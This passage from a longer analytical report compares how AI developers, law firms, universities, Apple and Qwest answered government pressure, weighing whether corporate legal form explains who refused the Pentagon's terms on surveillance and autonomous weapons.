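The government's need for Anthropic's products gave the company more leverage, because officials who want a company's next model have a reason not to destroy the company. In April, while the Pentagon was defending its designation, Amodei discussed possible collaboration on Mythos with senior White House officials. According to news reports that Lin cited, the National Security Agency and NASA were starting to use the model around the same time. But the government can also want more control over a company because it values the company's model, and two months later the Commerce Department restricted Mythos and one other model.

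## How other organisations responded to pressure, and whether legal form explains it

OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's company xAI also faced the Pentagon's terms in 2026, and all three accepted them. They had started from a similar commercial position to Anthropic's. All four developers received contracts in July 2025, each worth up to $200 million, according to the Pentagon's digital technology and AI office (CDAO, 2025). *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* draws on more than 400 pages of the paperwork, which Biddle (2026) obtained through a lawsuit. Each company had agreed to build prototypes for uses from logistics to "warfighting", and to exchange information with the Pentagon.

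### What the other three developers agreed to

xAI signed first. On 23 February, Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026) reported that it had accepted "all lawful use" of its model Grok in the military's classified systems. Axios mentioned no exceptions like the two that Anthropic wanted.

xAI had once had a public purpose in its charter. It began as a Nevada benefit corporation, a form similar to Delaware's PBC, with a duty to have a "material positive impact on society and the environment", as The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure* noted. The nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) later found in corporate filings that xAI had given up this status, despite what the company had told at least one court. xAI had dropped it by May 2024, long before the Pentagon's demand. It had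 no trust or foundation above its board, so its shareholders did not need an outsider's consent.

In February 2026 xAI merged into SpaceX, Musk's rocket company. Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026) says SpaceX grew on lucrative government contracts. US government agencies supplied a fifth of its 2025 revenue of about $18.7 billion, according to Washington Technology's *SpaceX's S-1 lays out its government work and market ambitions* (2026). That is about $3.7 billion a year, many times the value of any Pentagon AI contract. SpaceX warned investors that a worse relationship with the Trump administration could harm this business, as Washington Technology's *SpaceX’s biggest risk factor might be Elon Musk* (2026) reported.

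OpenAI signed an agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February, hours after the Pentagon punished Anthropic. It agreed to let its models be used for "all lawful purposes" but says it kept three limits: the models may not be used for mass surveillance of Americans, to direct autonomous weapons, or to make high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) explains how OpenAI expects to enforce these limits. Its models run only on cloud servers, not on devices such as drones. OpenAI controls the safety filters, and its own security-cleared staff help the government use the models. The company also says the contract refers to surveillance and weapons rules as they stood at signing, so the Pentagon could not widen the permitted uses by relaxing its own policies.

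The published wording is narrower than these promises. The weapons clause applies only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", and the Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" but does not ban them. Most of the protection therefore comes from keeping the models in the cloud, where a drone that has lost its connection cannot use them. A connected drone still might.

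On surveillance, the first version ruled out only "unconstrained" monitoring of Americans' private information. Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage* called OpenAI's claim to have prevented mass surveillance "misleading at best". On 2 March, amid protests from staff and customers, OpenAI announced a new clause forbidding deliberate tracking of Americans, including with data bought from brokers. Amodei had complained about this gap. The Pentagon also confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would need a separate agreement. The new clause covers only intentional surveillance, so it may not cover information the military collects about Americans while watching someone else.

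OpenAI thus obtained something close to one of Anthropic's two limits within days of Anthropic's punishment. The Pentagon may have objected less to the limit than to Anthropic's insistence on it, or it may have wanted to show that other suppliers were easier to deal with. Altman later apologised for a deal that looked "sloppy and opportunistic" (Nolan, 2026, *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*).

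Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, reported that a version of OpenAI's contract released in September called for a model with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI said this was an early draft and that the Pentagon had agreed to remove the phrase. A government lawyer first told Biddle that the document was the signed contract, then withdrew the statement within hours. If OpenAI's account is right, its negotiators did refuse a Pentagon request, but the public learned of it only because a journalist sued.

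Google agreed in late April to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models in classified systems for any lawful purpose. Its contract says the technology "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Lawyers told Nolan that this wording does not bind the Pentagon. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI also thought Google would have to remove technical safeguards that blocked a lawful use. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) notes that OpenAI, by contrast, says it has "full discretion" over its safeguards. But OpenAI has published less of its contract, so its terms may look stronger than they are.

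In February, Google withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms after an internal ethics review, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal*. Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX to Compete in Pentagon Contest for Autonomous Drone Tech* (2026) reported that SpaceX and xAI were competing in a contest for the same technology. Although Google declined to build this weapon, it gave up control over how the military uses its general-purpose model.

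The Pentagon, which the administration now calls the War Department, later announced classified-network agreements with eight companies. Four of them (Google, NVIDIA, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud division) belong to corporate groups that have invested in Anthropic.

### One refusal among four developers

| Developer | Legal form in February 2026 | Response to the Pentagon's terms |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | PBC, with a trust electing directors | Refused to drop two limits |
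| OpenAI | PBC controlled by a nonprofit | Accepted, with limits it says it can enforce |
| Google | Ordinary company | Accepted, with limits that lawyers consider unenforceable |
| xAI | Ordinary company, merging into SpaceX | Accepted, with no announced exceptions |

The only developer that refused has a mission structure, and so does the one that accepted with the strongest stated limits. This pattern would be expected if mission structures helped, but it could easily arise by chance. If exactly one of the four developers was going to refuse for reasons unrelated to its legal form, there was an even chance that it would be one of the two with mission structures, Anthropic and OpenAI.

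The four cases are weak evidence that legal form matters, as some invented probabilities illustrate. If legal form makes no difference and every developer has a 25% chance of refusing, there is about a 21% chance that exactly one of the two companies with mission structures refuses and neither of the other two does. If a mission structure instead raises the chance of refusal from 10% to 40%, a very large effect, the chance of the same result is about 39%. The result is therefore less than twice as likely under the second assumption as under the first.

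Even that calculation is too generous, because it treats the four decisions as independent. OpenAI had seen Anthropic punished and knew the Pentagon needed a replacement when it signed. Google had two more months to watch what happened, and Nolan notes that the company could argue refusing would expose it to legal and business risks.

The founders also chose the legal forms. Founders who worry about how others might use their technology are more likely to set up a trust and more likely to refuse a military contract, so the two could occur together even if the trust itself has no effect. Anthropic's founders, for example, had left OpenAI partly over safety before they designed the Trust. A fair test would have to assign trusts to developers at random, which isn't possible.

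Google and SpaceX help separate the effect of a public mission from the effect of protection against investors. Google's co-founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold a majority of the votes at its parent company, and Musk controls most of the votes at SpaceX. Outside shareholders therefore could not have forced either company to accept the Pentagon's terms, but both accepted them.

### Law firms and universities

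American law firms and private universities have no outside investors. In 2025 the Trump administration pressured both with threats and punishments much like those it later used against Anthropic.

President Trump issued executive orders against law firms that had employed his opponents or represented causes he disliked. According to the Washington Examiner's *Court allows DOJ to proceed with appeal over law firm executive orders*, the orders sought to suspend lawyers' security clearances, keep the firms away from federal buildings and officials, and make government contractors disclose whether they had hired the firms. The disclosure requirement targeted the firms through their clients, as Hegseth's boycott later targeted Anthropic through its customers.

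The law firms Perkins Coie, Jenner & Block, WilmerHale and Susman Godfrey sued, and each won a permanent block on the executive order against it. The judges were appointed by presidents of both parties, according to The Public's Radio's *A fourth judge has blocked a Trump executive order*. Nine other firms made deals, pledging a total of $940 million in free legal work, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Rattles Top Law Firms Before Bowing Out of Court Fight* (2026). Individual pledges ranged from $40 million to $125 million, according to ABA Journal's *Judge says Trump executive order cuts Susman off at the knees*.

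The government appealed its four losses. In March 2026 it moved to drop the appeals but soon changed its mind, and the court allowed it to continue. The three judges who heard the case in May included Neomi Rao, who later voted to uphold Anthropic's designation. A lawyer quoted in Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Makes Little Headway in Push to Revive Trump Law Firm Orders* thought the government's best hopes were a dissent from Rao or reviving the part of the orders that revoked security clearances.

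More than twice as many firms settled as sued, but four of the five that the president had already punished with full executive orders sued. The fifth, Paul Weiss, settled for $40 million in free work, less than 2% of its annual revenue. The other eight firms that settled did so before receiving an order. A firm that has received an order has already suffered some of the damage it might have avoided cheaply by settling earlier, and it has something definite to challenge in court.

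Law firms are an imperfect test of what happens without investors, because the partners own the firm and risk their own income if they vote to fight. Private universities are closer to Anthropic's Trust because they have no owners and their governing boards choose most or all of their own successors.

Harvard and Columbia are both rich, private, nonprofit research universities, and the administration accused both of tolerating antisemitism on campus. In March 2025 it cancelled about $400 million of Columbia's federal grants and contracts. Columbia accepted most of the administration's demands within two weeks. In July it agreed to pay $200 million over three years, plus $21 million to settle claims about the treatment of Jewish employees, and to accept an outside monitor. The government restored most of the grants.

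In April 2025 the Trump administration sent Harvard demands covering its hiring, admissions and internal governance. Harvard refused, the administration froze more than $2 billion of its funding, and Harvard sued. In September Judge Allison Burroughs ruled that the freeze was unlawful retaliation against Harvard's speech and that officials had ignored the required procedures. The government appealed in December. Harvard had also sued over the administration's attempt to stop it from enrolling foreign students. It negotiated during the litigation, and in the autumn of 2025 President Trump said a $500 million settlement was close.

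Harvard was the only university to sue over a funding freeze aimed at it alone. By the end of 2025, six other universities, including Columbia, had made agreements with the administration. Brown promised $50 million for job training, Cornell agreed to $60 million in payments and research spending, and Northwestern agreed to pay $75 million. The University of Pennsylvania and the public University of Virginia changed their policies without paying.

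Having no outside investors was not enough to make these organisations refuse. Their leaders still had staff to pay, clients or students to keep, and government permissions to protect.

### Ordinary companies that refused

In February 2016 a magistrate judge in California ordered Apple, an ordinary company, to write software that would help the FBI unlock an iPhone. One of the two attackers who killed 14 people in San Bernardino in December 2015 had used the phone. Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, published a letter opposing the order, and the company asked the judge to cancel it. Apple argued that the software could endanger every iPhone user and that the law did not let a court force a company to write it.

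The day before the March hearing, the government said an outside party had offered a way into the phone. It dropped the case a week later, so no judge decided whether Apple had to comply. Apple had used its right to challenge the order before obeying it, and nobody learned whether it would have complied after a final defeat.

In 2018 Apple moved its Chinese customers' iCloud data to servers run by a state-backed company, because Chinese law required local storage. Apple had the same chief executive, Tim Cook, and the same legal form as in 2016, when it fought an FBI demand to help unlock an iPhone. But the Chinese government could have shut Apple out of one of its largest markets, and Apple had little hope of winning against it in court.

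After the attacks of September 2001, the NSA informally asked large American phone companies, including Qwest, for records of their customers' calls. USA Today reported in 2006, citing people with knowledge of the talks, that Qwest's chief executive, Joseph Nacchio, refused because the agency had no court order. The agency reportedly suggested that Qwest might lose classified contracts if it refused. Nacchio resigned in 2002 over allegations about the company's accounts, but his successor did not agree to the request either and ended the talks in 2004.

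Qwest's refusal kept its customers' records out of the programme at the time, but the NSA collected records from other companies. Nacchio later went to prison for insider trading. He said the government had withheld contracts and prosecuted him for turning down an NSA request made before the attacks. He never proved this in court, and prosecutors had an ordinary reason to charge him, because there was evidence that he had sold shares while knowing of Qwest's financial problems.

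Apple and Qwest had no mission structure and still refused, so a company can resist without one. Their refusals are famous partly because most companies in their position cooperate, so these two cases don't show how often companies resist.

### What separated those that refused from those that yielded

Dependence on the government explains some of the differences. Columbia received about $1.3 billion a year from the federal government, roughly a fifth of its revenue. Harvard received $686 million for research, about 11% of its revenue, and its $53 billion endowment was more than three times the size of Columbia's. Harvard could therefore survive a funding freeze for longer. SpaceX's reliance on federal customers and Anthropic's small income from the Pentagon also fit this explanation.

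Google fits less well. A contract worth at most $200 million is trivial for a company with hundreds of billions of dollars in annual revenue. However, Google was defending two antitrust cases from the Justice Department, and it sells cloud services across the government. No public evidence connects either fact to its decision. Qwest refused even though it wanted government contracts and badly needed money.

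Good prospects in court matter less than one might expect. A judge temporarily blocked much of the Perkins Coie order on 12 March 2025, six days after the president signed it, and all nine settlements came later. The firms that settled could see that a court was willing to stop the punishment, but many earned most of their money from corporate deals. Their clients wanted lawyers whom federal regulators would welcome, and a court could not order a client to stay. Susman Godfrey, by contrast, specialises in trials, where a reputation for fighting the government may attract clients.

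Rivals add to this danger. Brad Karp, who then chaired Paul Weiss, told colleagues that other firms had tried to take its clients and lawyers while it was under attack. The Pentagon had a deal with OpenAI within hours of punishing Anthropic. Replacing Claude took longer, and Axios reported in late April that the military was still using it. In August ChatGPT and Grok joined Gemini on GenAI.mil (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). When a rival can take the work, a company loses more by refusing and puts less pressure on the government. The FBI could not hire a competitor to Apple, because nobody else could make an iPhone accept new system software. This gave Apple leverage, but it also gave officials a reason to seek an order.

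Google gave up Project Maven in 2018 because of staff pressure, but in 2026 it went ahead with the new agreement even though around a thousand employees signed a letter against it. Laura Nolan, an engineer who had resigned over Maven, said that layoffs had since weakened workers and that Google had closed many of the internal channels they used to organise. Google's legal form was the same in both years, so it cannot explain the change.

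The convictions of leaders probably explain more than any of these, but they are hard to measure. People tend to infer a leader's strong principles from a refusal, then use those principles to explain it. Amodei's case is better evidence than most because he had put his limits in writing before the ultimatum. Nacchio's convictions can't fully explain Qwest's refusal, which continued after he left. Its lawyers' doubts about whether the request was legal may have mattered more.

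A company can also accept a contract out of conviction. OpenAI said it signed partly to calm relations between the Pentagon and AI developers, and because it thought its technical controls would prevent abuse better than a usage policy would. A director who sincerely believed this could vote for the contract on grounds of public benefit.

### What is left for legal form to explain

In these cases, legal form explains little about who refuses in the first place. Law firms with the same kind of ownership responded in opposite ways, as did two very similar universities and two AI developers with mission structures. Google and Apple each resisted in one dispute and complied in another without changing their legal form. A mission structure might still make refusal somewhat more likely, but either the effect is small compared with that of differences in leadership and exposure to the government,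 or there are too few cases to reveal it.

Legal form is more likely to affect how long a refusal lasts than whether a company refuses at first. Directors often have to make the first decision in days, before shareholders could call a vote, whereas a long dispute gives investors time to replace an ordinary board. Nossel doubted in March that Amodei would hold out permanently if no court helped. Anthropic was still excluded from Pentagon systems in November, but Judge Lin's ruling had protected most of its other business, so its case does not show how long it would have held out without a court's help.

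Anthropic's investors have not yet visibly put much strain on its structure either. Albergotti (2026) reported in *Anthropic's investors don't have its back in its fight with the Pentagon* that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, declined to take Anthropic's side when the dispute came up in a meeting with Hegseth. One investor feared that speaking out would make matters worse, and another said Anthropic had asked for silence. This was weak support, but not an attempt to make the company settle.

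A clearer test would be a long dispute in which large investors wanted to give in and only the trustees' votes stopped them. None of the cases here comes close. Qwest, an ordinary company, resisted the NSA's request for about three years, but the request was secret, so its shareholders had no chance to object.
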